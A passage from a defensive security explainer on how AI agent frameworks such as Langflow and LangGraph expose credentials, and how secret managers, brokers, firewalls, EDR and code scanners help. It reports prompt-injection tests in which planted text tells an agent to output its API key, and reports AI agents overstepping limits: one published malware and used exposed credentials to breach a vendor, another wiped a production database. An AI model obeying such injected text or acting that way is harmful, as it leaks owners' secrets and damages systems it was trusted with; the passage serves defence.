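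The `model` object adds the key to the request this line sends, so the key doesn't appear in the line itself. Any code in the process could run the same line repeatedly at the shop's expense without displaying the key.

Anyone who used CVE-2026-55255 to run another Langflow user's flow could likewise use that user's credentials without knowing them. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who also tried to extract the keys. On 25 June, the attacker listed the flows on a server, then ran them with the message "leak api keys". Clark does not report that any flow disclosed a key. Frameworks normally send a provider's key separately from the prompt, so the model doesn't receive it. The message would therefore work only on a flow that had put a key in the prompt or could look one up.

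Some flows could look up a credential. CVE-2026-10128, also covered in IBM's bulletin, let any signed-in user read the server's environment variables through a built-in Langflow component, even if the administrator had disabled custom components. LangGrinch, a vulnerability in LangChain, also exposed environment variables.

If an intruder only used a key through the server, removing the intruder ends the access, but an intruder who copied the key can keep using it until somebody revokes it. A team can rarely prove that nobody copied a key, so it should normally assume that somebody did.

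### Keys printed by agent skills

The largest study of accidental disclosure concerns skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, as of 12 February 2026.

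They first searched the code and instructions for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate in its own container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and supplied fake keys with a unique marker so that they could trace any leak. Each skill had three ordinary runs and three in which the material it processed contained a hostile instruction, such as a web page telling the agent to output its API key. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously:

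| Verdict | Skills |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless, for example because the skill sent a key only where it said it would | 907 |
| Vulnerable through a developer's mistake | 437 |
| Malicious | 83 |

The 520 vulnerable or malicious skills in the study made up 3.1 per cent of the sample and contained 1,708 separate issues. Of the 437 vulnerable skills, 352 (80.5 per cent) exposed information through logs, debugging output or similar channels. These exposures accounted for 73.5 per cent of the individual issues in the vulnerable skills.

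These leaks usually began when a developer printed a token while testing and forgot to remove the print statement. On the developer's own machine, the token would only have appeared on the screen, but an agent framework adds printed output to the model's context, so someone can later ask the model to repeat it. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens after the old one expires.

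Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the affected skills leaked credentials during normal execution. This seems inconsistent with their classification, in which 237 skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and counted as vulnerable because of what happened under attack. But the study may also have missed some leaks, because its code analysis did not track keys copied to another variable and each sandbox run stopped after two minutes.

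The researchers did not test LangChain, LangGraph or Langflow, so the 80.5 per cent figure should not be applied to them. An ordinary LangChain tool passes its return value to the model, while anything it prints goes to the server's output and perhaps its logs. A forgotten line that prints a key would therefore expose it to different people than in the study. The exception is a tool that runs commands or Python code and returns whatever they print, which recreates the problem the study found.

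Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model sees it. This should work well for keys with a standard prefix, such as AWS's `AKIA`. A filter is much less likely to recognise a database password, which could be any string of characters.

### What attackers took from Langflow servers

The attacker who copied the environment variables of one of Sysdig's decoys in March also searched the application's folder for `.env` and database files, and read the `.env` files. SecurityWeek reports that attackers using CVE-2026-0768 also sought environment variables, secret keys and SSH access from VulnCheck's decoys.

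The best record of what happens next is *NATS-as-C2* (Clark, 2026), which describes an attack that Sysdig investigated in May. Sysdig could see both the theft of the keys and their later use, so the server was probably another decoy.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 09:12 | The attacker exploited CVE-2026-33017 and copied the process's environment variables, including a pair of AWS keys |
| 09:21 | The attacker called AWS to confirm that the keys worked |
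| 09:21–13:39 | The attacker used the keys to explore storage, servers, costs and permissions, and tried to run paid language models |
| 14:03 | The attacker returned to Langflow and tried to install a program that would search for more keys |

That program could test keys for AWS and several AI providers as soon as it found them. The attacker seems to have planned to collect keys in bulk and use or sell the ones that worked.

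Other intruders wanted the server's processing power. Reiter and colleagues describe a second attacker on VulnCheck's decoys, who mined cryptocurrency and then searched for further targets. Trend Micro, another security company, followed a mining campaign through 19 days of attacks on Langflow and found that the campaign's software dated back to at least May 2024. The miners had added Langflow to the targets they already attacked, and better protection for keys would have made no difference to them.

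Decoys contain whatever their owners put there, so none of these accounts shows how many credentials real organisations lost.

### One process with four credentials

Suppose the shop's agent process holds these four credentials. The numbers are invented:

- **A model key** pays for calls to the model but gives no access to stored records.
- **The database administrator's password** can read and change 40,000 orders, 10,000 saved conversations, and 5,000 staff and supplier records.
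- **A customer-records token** can read and edit 25,000 customer profiles.
- **A cloud key** can read, replace and delete 60,000 files.

An intruder in this process can read and change 140,000 records and files. An intruder who copies the credentials keeps that access until the shop revokes them, even after being removed from the server.

The shop makes three changes. It first replaces the administrator's password with two narrower database accounts. One can only read orders, and the other can read and write saved conversations, as LangGraph's checkpointer requires. Neither can open the staff and supplier records.

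The shop then replaces the permanent customer-records token and cloud key with versions that expire after an hour. The process can request new ones.

Finally, it moves both credentials into a separate service, which makes the sensitive calls for the agent. The agent can use this service only to look up a signed-in customer's profile or add a new invoice to the cloud files. If 200 customers use the chat during the break-in, the intruder can look up those 200 profiles.

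| Arrangement | Can read while inside | Can change while inside | Can read a day later with stolen copies | Can change a day later with stolen copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original four credentials | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| With narrower database accounts | 135,000 | 95,000 | 135,000 | 95,000 |
| With one-hour tokens as well | 135,000 | 95,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| With the separate service as well | 50,200 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

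The separate service helps during the break-in, but the one-hour tokens help only after the shop has regained control of the server. Until then, the intruder's code can request new tokens just as the agent does.

Most of the records the intruder can still read are orders. A read-only account prevents changes, but the intruder can use it to copy the whole table. If the shop also moved order lookups into the separate service, and each of the 200 customers had one order, the intruder could read about 10,400 records instead of 50,200.

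The figure of 10,000 saved conversations understates the danger, because someone who can still write to them could forge a refund approval. If LangGraph's loader still had its permissive default, they could also get back into the server by planting a checkpoint that runs code. The shop should therefore first change the password to the database that holds these conversations. If it had set that database to accept connections only from its own servers, a stolen password would not work from anywhere else, and the last two columns of the bottom two rows would be zero.

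### Secret managers

A secret manager is a service that stores credentials and gives them to authorised programs. It keeps keys out of source code, `.env` files and database backups. A team can change a key in one place, and the manager can record which program fetched it and when.

A secrets manager gives little protection against an intruder who runs code in the agent's process, because it authenticates the process rather than the person whose code is running in it. If the process is allowed to fetch every secret at will, the intruder can too.

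Langflow can store users' credentials in the Kubernetes secret store instead of its database. Langflow's example permissions let the server read, create, change and delete secrets in its namespace (a separate section of a Kubernetes cluster). They don't let it list the secrets, but each secret is named after a user's identifier, which code running as Langflow can probably find in the database. The secret store therefore protects the credentials if someone steals the database file, but an attacker who controls the server can still collect them.

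EnterpriseDB recommends that customers keep only low-risk credentials, such as those for test databases, in the shared flow builder, and supply production credentials when they deploy a flow. Each deployed flow has its own namespace for its secrets, so an intruder in one flow would find only that flow's credentials.

### Short-lived tokens

In the attack that Clark timed, the attacker used the stolen AWS keys for 4 hours and 18 minutes. A one-hour token copied at 09:12 would have expired by 10:12, preventing almost three and a half hours of that use. A five-minute token would have expired before the attacker first tried it.

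This assumes the attacker did not go back for another token. The Langflow server was still vulnerable and the attacker returned that afternoon, so getting another would probably have been easy. Short token lifetimes work best when the team also removes the intruder quickly.

A short token lifetime is also pointless if the process stores a permanent credential that can renew the token, such as a refresh token. Langflow's runtime for serving flows without the visual editor avoids this by accepting short-lived access tokens for connections and rejecting refresh tokens. Its `--no-env-fallback` option also stops a served flow from taking credentials from the environment, so the flow can use only those its caller supplies. An intruder could still collect the credentials that callers supply during the break-in.

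### Brokers and narrower rights

The shop's separate service is a broker. It holds the keys and makes calls for a process that never receives them and so cannot leak them. Whether the broker also prevents misuse depends on which requests it allows. If it forwarded every request to the customer-records system, the intruder could read all 25,000 profiles without seeing the token.

The broker therefore has to check each request against something the agent process cannot forge. In the example, the shop's login service could sign a statement that a particular customer is signed in, and the broker could verify the signature. If the broker instead relied on the agent to identify the customer, the intruder could name any customer. A broker that issued refunds could check the staff member's approval itself, so that a forged message in a checkpoint would not trigger a refund.

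A broker is another server to build and maintain, and it collects valuable keys in one place. LiteLLM's server can act as a broker for model keys. The attacker Clark describes probed a LiteLLM server for its master key before breaking into Langflow. A broker should therefore run separately from the agent and contain as little code as possible.

Narrowing the agent's permissions requires no extra service, so it is the easiest improvement in the example. A team can begin by listing the calls its agent makes in a normal week and removing every permission those calls don't use. Chen and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for the usual arrangement, in which installed code inherits all the host process's permissions without anyone granting it a particular credential. Narrower permissions reduce what that code inherits, but all code in the process still shares the permissions that remain.

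### Limits on outgoing connections

A firewall can restrict a server to an allowlist of outside addresses. Clark notes that Langflow usually needs to reach only certain model providers and databases. An allowlist would have stopped the attackers in March from sending their own servers what they had copied. It would also have blocked the key-searching program from May, which had to connect to a messaging server that its operator controlled.

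Limiting outgoing connections to permitted services would not have blocked every way out. An attacker may be able to read stolen data in the server's reply to their own request, which needs no new outgoing connection. They can also send data through a permitted service. For example, if the shop's agent is allowed to upload files to a cloud provider, an intruder might upload the stolen records to a different account with that provider. Attackers can also hide data in the domain names they make the server look up, so the team has to control those lookups too.

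An agent that searches the web can't work if it can reach only a short allowlist of addresses. The team can run the search tool in a separate process that has wide internet access but no credentials, and keep the agent's main process on the allowlist.

Restricting where a key works also helps. Some cloud services can refuse a key unless the request comes from the customer's own network. If the AWS keys in May had been restricted this way, the attacker could not have used them from another machine, though code on the Langflow server still could have.

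### Spending caps

In May, the attacker tried to use the stolen AWS keys to run paid models at the owner's expense. A spending cap limits that loss. If the shop normally spends £40 a day on its model and sets a firm limit of £100, a thief can cost it at most £100 a day. But the thief could use up the allowance and stop the support agent from answering customers. A separate key and cap for each application would keep the shop's other programs running.

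A team that caps use of a model key should check whether its provider stops calls at the limit or only sends an alert. The cap doesn't protect data or limit cryptocurrency mining on the team's own server. Limiting the server's processing power would reduce the miners' profit.

### Rotation after an incident

Rotating a credential means issuing a new one and revoking the old one. A team should first remove the intruder and close the flaw, or the new credentials may be stolen too. It should then replace every credential the process could reach, even if it has found no evidence of misuse. Aqua's incomplete rotation before the LiteLLM compromise illustrates the risk of missing a few.

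Deleting a credential does not revoke it. According to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, a key removed from Langflow remains valid at the provider, so the team has to revoke it there. The skills study found the same problem in public code. Developers fixed 91.6 per cent of the cases where they had written a credential directly into a skill, but copies of removed credentials remained in more than 50 forks owned by other people.

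The new key also has to replace the old one everywhere it was used. Langflow updates the credentials it imported from the environment, but it keeps any value a user has saved personally, and that user must replace it. The team should also look for accounts and keys the intruder created with the stolen credentials, because revoking the originals will not disable them.

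## What firewalls, endpoint tools and code scanners can see

A team can revoke stolen keys only once it knows about a break-in. Many organisations rely on a web application firewall (WAF) and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software to detect break-ins. In June 2026 VentureBeat argued that both often miss attacks on agent frameworks. Whether they do depends on the attack and on what the agent normally does.

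### What a WAF inspects

A web application firewall (WAF) sits between the internet and a web application. It checks the address, headers and body of each incoming request against rules, which might match fragments of SQL or `../` in a file name. It can block a request that matches a rule or only log it. Some WAFs also check the application's replies for patterns such as card numbers.

Suppose the shop's staff search old conversations with requests like this one:

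```json
{"filter": {"source": "input"}}
```

JSON allows several ways of writing the same character, so a WAF that treats the body as plain text may miss a suspicious character. A WAF that parses the JSON will decode the character first, but its rules may check only values, such as `input`, and skip keys, such as `source`. Some products let the administrator choose which parts to check.

A WAF inspects only the traffic that passes through it. The shop's calls to its model provider, the provider's replies and the queries to the checkpoint database normally take other routes. A WAF in front of the public website does not protect an internal tool that staff reach directly.

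### What EDR records

EDR software runs on the server itself. It records which programs start, what started them, which files they change and which addresses they connect to. Rules or human analysts then look for suspicious combinations, such as this one:

```
python  (the shop's agent)
└── sh -c "echo hello"
```

The command only prints a word, but an alert would still be reasonable because the agent has started a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Intruders often start a shell after finding a flaw in a web server, and a shell started by a web server is a standard alert in endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools.

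EDR does not normally record function calls inside a Python program. Building an object or reading a value from the program's own memory starts no process, changes no file and opens no connection. Many products also leave out most file reads because a busy server makes so many.

### VentureBeat's argument

Louis Columbus published the argument in VentureBeat on 19 June. As The Executive Brief's *3 AI agent frameworks let attackers reach your keys and shells* retells it, a WAF might not watch what the MessagePack decoder does inside LangGraph's checkpointer, and EDR might record process activity that looks routine for an agent. The argument has four premises:

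1. The harmful step happens inside a library call.
2. A WAF never sees that call.
3. EDR sees only the call's outward effects.
4. Agents routinely start processes and call outside services, so those effects look normal.

If all four are true, both tools can work as designed and still miss the attack.

A WAF works by recognising the request that leads to damage. In the LangChain and LangGraph flaws, the harmful step happens inside a library, where no WAF can observe it, just as the damage in ordinary SQL injection happens inside a database. The location of the harmful step therefore matters only when the request looks harmless.

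Many of the requests used to attack Langflow looked malicious. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) reproduces one sent to Langflow's code validator, with Python code in its body to download a program, make it executable and run it. Cashdollar recommends using a web application firewall (WAF) and works for Akamai, which sells one, but anybody reading that request could tell what it was for. CrowdSec wrote a rule for a Langflow flaw exploitable with a single request to the address for profile pictures. The rule found matching requests in August, though CrowdSec can't count the ones it missed.

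Legitimate Langflow traffic can also look like an attack. *Breaking AI Orchestration*, from the security company Rubrik's Zero Labs, describes sending a short greeting to one of Langflow's public chatbots. The browser sent about 50 KB, because the request included the complete flow and the Python code of every component. A WAF rule that blocked Python code at this address would have blocked ordinary visitors. Some WAFs also inspect only the first part of a large request body, so they might have missed an attacker's code that came later.

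EDR detects only the outward effects of an attack, but those can provide a lot of evidence. In the attack Cashdollar describes, Python started a shell, the shell started a download tool, and a new program appeared in the temporary folder, ran and contacted its operator. EDR could have recorded each of these events. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, has published a rule for detecting a Langflow process that starts a shell. It wrote the rule for JADEPUFFER, an attack in which an AI agent encrypted and wiped a production database.

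However, an intruder who can run Python doesn't need a shell. Python can read files and send data over the network by itself, so EDR has little to detect beyond an unfamiliar connection.

### When an attack looks like normal work

Such effects look normal in some agents but not in others. A coding agent may start a shell hundreds of times a day, so one more will not stand out. The shop's refund agent calls a model provider and two databases. It has no reason to start a shell, so even one should raise an alert.

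Code that could produce such effects is common. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) searched 67 public repositories of agent software for sensitive operations, such as running commands, opening files or contacting other machines, and found 23,866 of them across 19 per cent of the source files. This is a count of places in the code, not of how often a particular server executes them.

The June attack that ran other users' Langflow flows (CVE-2026-55255) supports the premise better. According to Sysdig, as reported by Help Net Security, the attack needed only two requests and used the platform's own "blessed" execution path. Langflow would have started the usual code with the usual credentials and connected to the usual services. A WAF would have received a well-formed request with a valid flow identifier, and could not have determined who owned the flow. It could have matched the attacker's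 message, "leak api keys", but the attacker could easily have reworded it.

In that case, only Langflow had the missing information about who owned the flow, so closer monitoring of processes or library calls would not have supplied it.

### Five attacks and their likely signals

The table applies the argument to five attacks from earlier sections. The entries are inferences from how the attacks and tools work.

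| Attack | WAF | EDR | Best additional evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL text in a filter key | A match, if the rules cover JSON keys | Nothing from the query; a new process if the attacker then runs a command | A log of SQL statements |
| Forged checkpoint written directly to the database | Nothing | Nothing distinctive from the write; perhaps a new process when the agent loads the row | A database audit log, or an alert on a refused class |
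| Environment secret resolved during streaming | Usually nothing on the way in; perhaps the key in the reply | Nothing from the lookup; perhaps an unfamiliar connection | Use of a decoy key |
| File read by the prompt loader | A match, if the request contains a suspicious path | Perhaps the read, if the product records it | A log of every file the process opens |
| Malicious package at import | Nothing | Reads of credential files, new processes and an unfamiliar connection | A package scanner |

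The filter-key attack, VentureBeat's main LangGraph example, is one of the easier ones to detect. A genuine key is a short name such as `source`, so a WAF could reject any key containing punctuation and rarely block a legitimate search. If the attacker then ran a system command, as in Porat's demonstration, EDR could detect that. The attack is hard to detect only if no WAF checks the keys and no EDR tool alerts on new processes.

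Porat's attack stored no row in the checkpoint table, so searching the table would not reveal the attack. The Executive Brief's *Langflow, LangGraph, LangChain get exploited via basic bugs, not “AI risk”* instead states that the attacker writes a fabricated row into the table.

A checkpoint written directly to the database never passes through the WAF. If the newsletter program from the earlier example wrote the row, EDR would record a program connecting to a database it uses every day. The first unusual event on the agent's server might come days later, when the agent loads the checkpoint. A forged refund approval would cause no unusual event even then, because it contains only text.

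The environment secret is the strongest example for VentureBeat's position, because the dangerous structure first appears in the model's reply and LangChain looks up the secret in the process's memory. A WAF that inspects replies might recognise a key with a standard prefix. But if the reply is streamed in small pieces, a filter that checks each piece separately would miss a key split between two of them.

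On a platform where users share prompt templates, the attacker's file path passes through the WAF when the attacker saves the template, but the later request that makes LangChain's prompt loader open the file may contain only the template's number. A rule that looks for `..` would also miss an absolute path. The loader's file-type check excluded `.env` files, although both Executive Brief articles give `.env` as an example of what it could read. An alert for `.env` alone would therefore miss the more likely targets, such as Docker's login file.

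Malicious packages like the LiteLLM releases produce the most activity for EDR to record, but many temporary build machines don't run EDR.

### What the claim rests on

Neither Executive Brief article describes a test in which someone attacked a monitored LangGraph or Langflow server and counted the alerts. The argument they present rests on reasoning, the published flaws and an interview with Merritt Baer, chief security officer of Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI systems. Check Point also sells such products. The counter-evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest too, since Akamai and CrowdSec both sell tools that filter requests.

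The reasoning is enough to establish what each tool can't observe, but not how often a well-configured product would miss a real attack. VentureBeat's use of "often" depends on that rate.

In an afternoon, a team can test what its own tools detect, using a copy of the server that holds no real keys. It can send a search whose filter key contains a stray apostrophe, have the agent run `echo hello`, have the agent read a dummy file placed outside the prompt folder, and save a test checkpoint with an unregistered class. If the `echo` command raises no alert, the team should fix that before it buys anything else.

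### Logging from inside Python

Python can report some of its own actions to a function called an audit hook. This one prints the names of files that the program opens and commands that it runs:

```python
import sys

def record(event, args):
    if event in {"open", "subprocess.Popen", "os.system"}:
        print(event, args[0])

sys.addaudithook(record)
```

The hook would print the path when the prompt loader opened Docker's login file, even if the EDR product ignored the read. The example prints only the first detail of each event because the full record of a new process can include its environment variables, and printing those could put secrets in the log.

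A Python audit hook receives only certain events. Reading an environment variable is not one of them, so the hook would miss the lookup that exposed secrets in LangChain. It may also miss a file opened by a package's compiled code. The hook is useful for detection but is not a sandbox. An intruder who can already run Python in the process can tamper with it, so the program should send each record to another machine immediately.

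Cisco has built runtime monitoring into LangChain through middleware, which is code that a developer can insert around the agent's steps. One mode records the agent's decisions and another blocks those that break a policy. The monitoring could reveal a model's request for an unusual tool. But middleware surrounds calls to models and tools, so it would not observe a deserialiser that runs while LangGraph loads the conversation.

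LangGraph's own allowlist can provide a more precise alert. In strict mode, a checkpoint that refers to a function outside the list indicates either a configuration mistake or an attack. Most alerts will come from mistakes, especially after a developer renames a class, but a reference to a function that starts programs deserves immediate attention. The allowlist will not trigger an alert for a forged message that uses only permitted types.

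### Tracing in the kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that starts programs, opens files and makes network connections for every other program. On Linux, eBPF lets a monitoring tool run small, checked programs inside the kernel whenever one of these events occurs. Some EDR products use eBPF.

Kodem's *Agentic AI Security* describes using eBPF to detect unexpected new processes, bulk access to secret files and unusual outgoing connections as soon as a malicious package runs. Kodem sells a product that does this. The claim is plausible for malware like that in the compromised LiteLLM package, which did all three. eBPF also runs in the kernel, so code inside the Python process can't switch it off as easily as an audit hook, unless the intruder gains administrator rights.

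Kernel tracing doesn't show why a program acted. It can record that Python opened a file, but not which customer's conversation led to it, so the team has to match the time of the event against the application's log. It also misses anything that happens entirely in the program's memory, such as building a LangChain object. Some hosting services don't let customers install kernel tracing tools.

Unfamiliar connections may be the most useful events to monitor, because several of these attacks end with one. After the attacks of March 2026, Sysdig told Langflow users to monitor outgoing traffic, according to Techzine. Monitoring outgoing traffic, like limiting it, works badly if the agent browses the web.

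### Database logs and decoy keys

A database audit log records which account ran which statement. If the shop kept its checkpoints in PostgreSQL, the log could show the newsletter program's account writing to the checkpoint table, which it should never do. The log would not help if an intruder used the agent's own account, or if an administrator had set it to record only logins and failed statements.

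SQLite has no server and no accounts, so it has no audit log of this kind. The application can ask Python to report each statement instead:

```python
connection.set_trace_callback(print)
```

Logging database statements would have recorded the second query in Porat's attack, which was the attack's only trace in the database layer. The logged statements may contain customers' personal data, so the team has to protect the log and delete old entries.

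None of these logs shows that a secret has left the process's memory, but a decoy key can. The shop could add a fake key to its environment variables, under the standard name for a cloud provider it doesn't use, and set an alert for any attempt to sign in with it. The attacker whom Clark timed in May tested stolen AWS keys within minutes, so a decoy there would have given the owner an early warning. A decoy would not catch an attacker who asked for only one variable, such as `OPENAI_API_KEY`.

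### Package scanners

Some package scanners compare installed versions with public advisories, while others examine a package's contents or behaviour for signs of malware.

Scanners that compare versions exist to find known flaws in imported packages. One with a complete inventory and a correct advisory database would flag langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.0 wherever it was installed. The second Executive Brief article claims that scanners miss the LangChain and LangGraph flaws because the flaws are in imported code, which is mostly wrong for scanners of this kind. They would not detect an attack on version 3.0.0, however, and they could not have flagged its flaw before the advisory.

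The delay is more serious with malicious packages. Kodem reports that scanners of this kind detected one group of packages only after disclosure, although the Python packages among them ran malicious code as soon as a program imported them. Scanners that examine package contents can react faster, as they did to LiteLLM's October release, but tests by Kan and colleagues showed how disguised code can evade them.

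A security scanner can itself give attackers access. CISA added the malicious code in the Trivy scanner to its catalogue of exploited flaws in March, according to AI Security Hub's *AI Security Signal Brief* (2026). In a separate case, an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI during an evaluation. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A security scanner installed it, exposing credentials that the model then used to enter a security vendor's systems. A scanner that installs or runs packages should therefore do so on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

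Removing the package may not remove the whole compromise either. SC Media also describes malware from May and June that exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. A scanner that checks only the list of installed packages would not detect a change to those files.

### Static analysis of agent programs

Static analysis examines source code without running it. A common form traces whether outside data can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query. Agent frameworks make this difficult, because they create connections that don't appear in the developer's own code:

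```python
@tool
def look_up_order(order_id):
    return orders.find(order_id)
```

Nothing in the shop's code calls `look_up_order`. The `@tool` line registers it with LangChain, which runs it when the model's output contains a call to it. A general-purpose analyser may treat the function as unused, or may not detect that the model supplies `order_id`. *AgentFlow* (2026) therefore builds a graph of the dependencies that frameworks create, whereas earlier analysers for agents mainly read the code's syntax to list its agents, tools and workflows.

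*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) presents ClawAudit, a set of hand-written rules based on past advisories and patches. Some rules cause false alarms because they judge a value by its variable name. Others miss a flaw because the dangerous value isn't visible on the line where the program uses it. The researchers suggest using such rules as a first layer, followed by an analysis of what the code means.

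Cui's study, from October 2026, tries to supply some of that meaning. Consider three tools that all run the same harmless command:

```python
@tool
def greet(name):
    subprocess.run(["echo", name])

@tool
def greet_shop(name):
    name = "Shop"
    subprocess.run(["echo", name])

@tool
def greet_staff(name):
    if name in {"Ana", "Ben"}:
        subprocess.run(["echo", name])
```

A scanner that only searches for `subprocess.run` reports the same finding three times, although the model controls the name in `greet`, cannot influence it in `greet_shop`, and can choose between two permitted names in `greet_staff`. Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, starts from the sensitive operation and traces the assignments backwards to check whether an outside value can reach it. It also looks for safeguards, such as the list of staff names, and draws a small graph of the evidence for a reviewer.

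| Result across the 67 repositories | Number of operations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive operations found | 23,866 | 100% |
| Evidence that an outside value may reach the operation | 9,821 | 41.15% |
| Evidence of a possible safeguard | 3,075 | 12.88% |
| Evidence specific to an agent framework | 749 | 3.14% |

The whole analysis took 50.8 minutes on a laptop, with a median of 9.6 seconds per repository, so a team could run it after every change. It found evidence of an outside value for 84 per cent of the operations that write files, but for only 11 per cent of calls to external tools, which is a weakness because calling tools is much of what agents do.

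These operations are not vulnerabilities in themselves. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests and confirmed one vulnerability. Another case is awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or restrictions that made them acceptable under the conditions tested. Cui did not choose the cases at random, so one in 22 is not a reliable estimate of how many findings are real flaws. The results do suggest that a team would spend most of its time on harmless findings.

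In a further test on nine cases, the full graph preserved 91.1 per cent of the relevant security information, compared with 40 per cent for a simpler graph and 20 per cent for a bare list of operations. The full graph also included all five known safeguards while the two simpler versions included none, but this difference is weaker evidence because Cui designed the simpler versions without safeguards. The test measures how much information a reviewer receives, not how many flaws the program finds or misses. The study has not been peer reviewed.

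Cui warns that the program records only whether a defence is present. An analyser could therefore count a faulty path check as a safeguard.

For the five attacks in the table, this kind of analysis would probably help most with the shop's own code, for example by showing that a web request supplies the keys of a checkpoint filter. It would be less likely to find the MessagePack flaw, because the team would have to scan LangGraph's source as well as its own. AgentSecGraph also mostly follows values within a small region of code, and a checkpoint passes through many functions after leaving the database. LangGrinch would be even harder to find, because its cause was a missing step in the serialiser.

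AgentSecGraph recovered no information about permissions from any of the 67 repositories, because permissions are mostly set outside the source code. It could show a reviewer that the model's output reaches the order database, but the reviewer would still have to check in the database whether the agent's account can delete orders.
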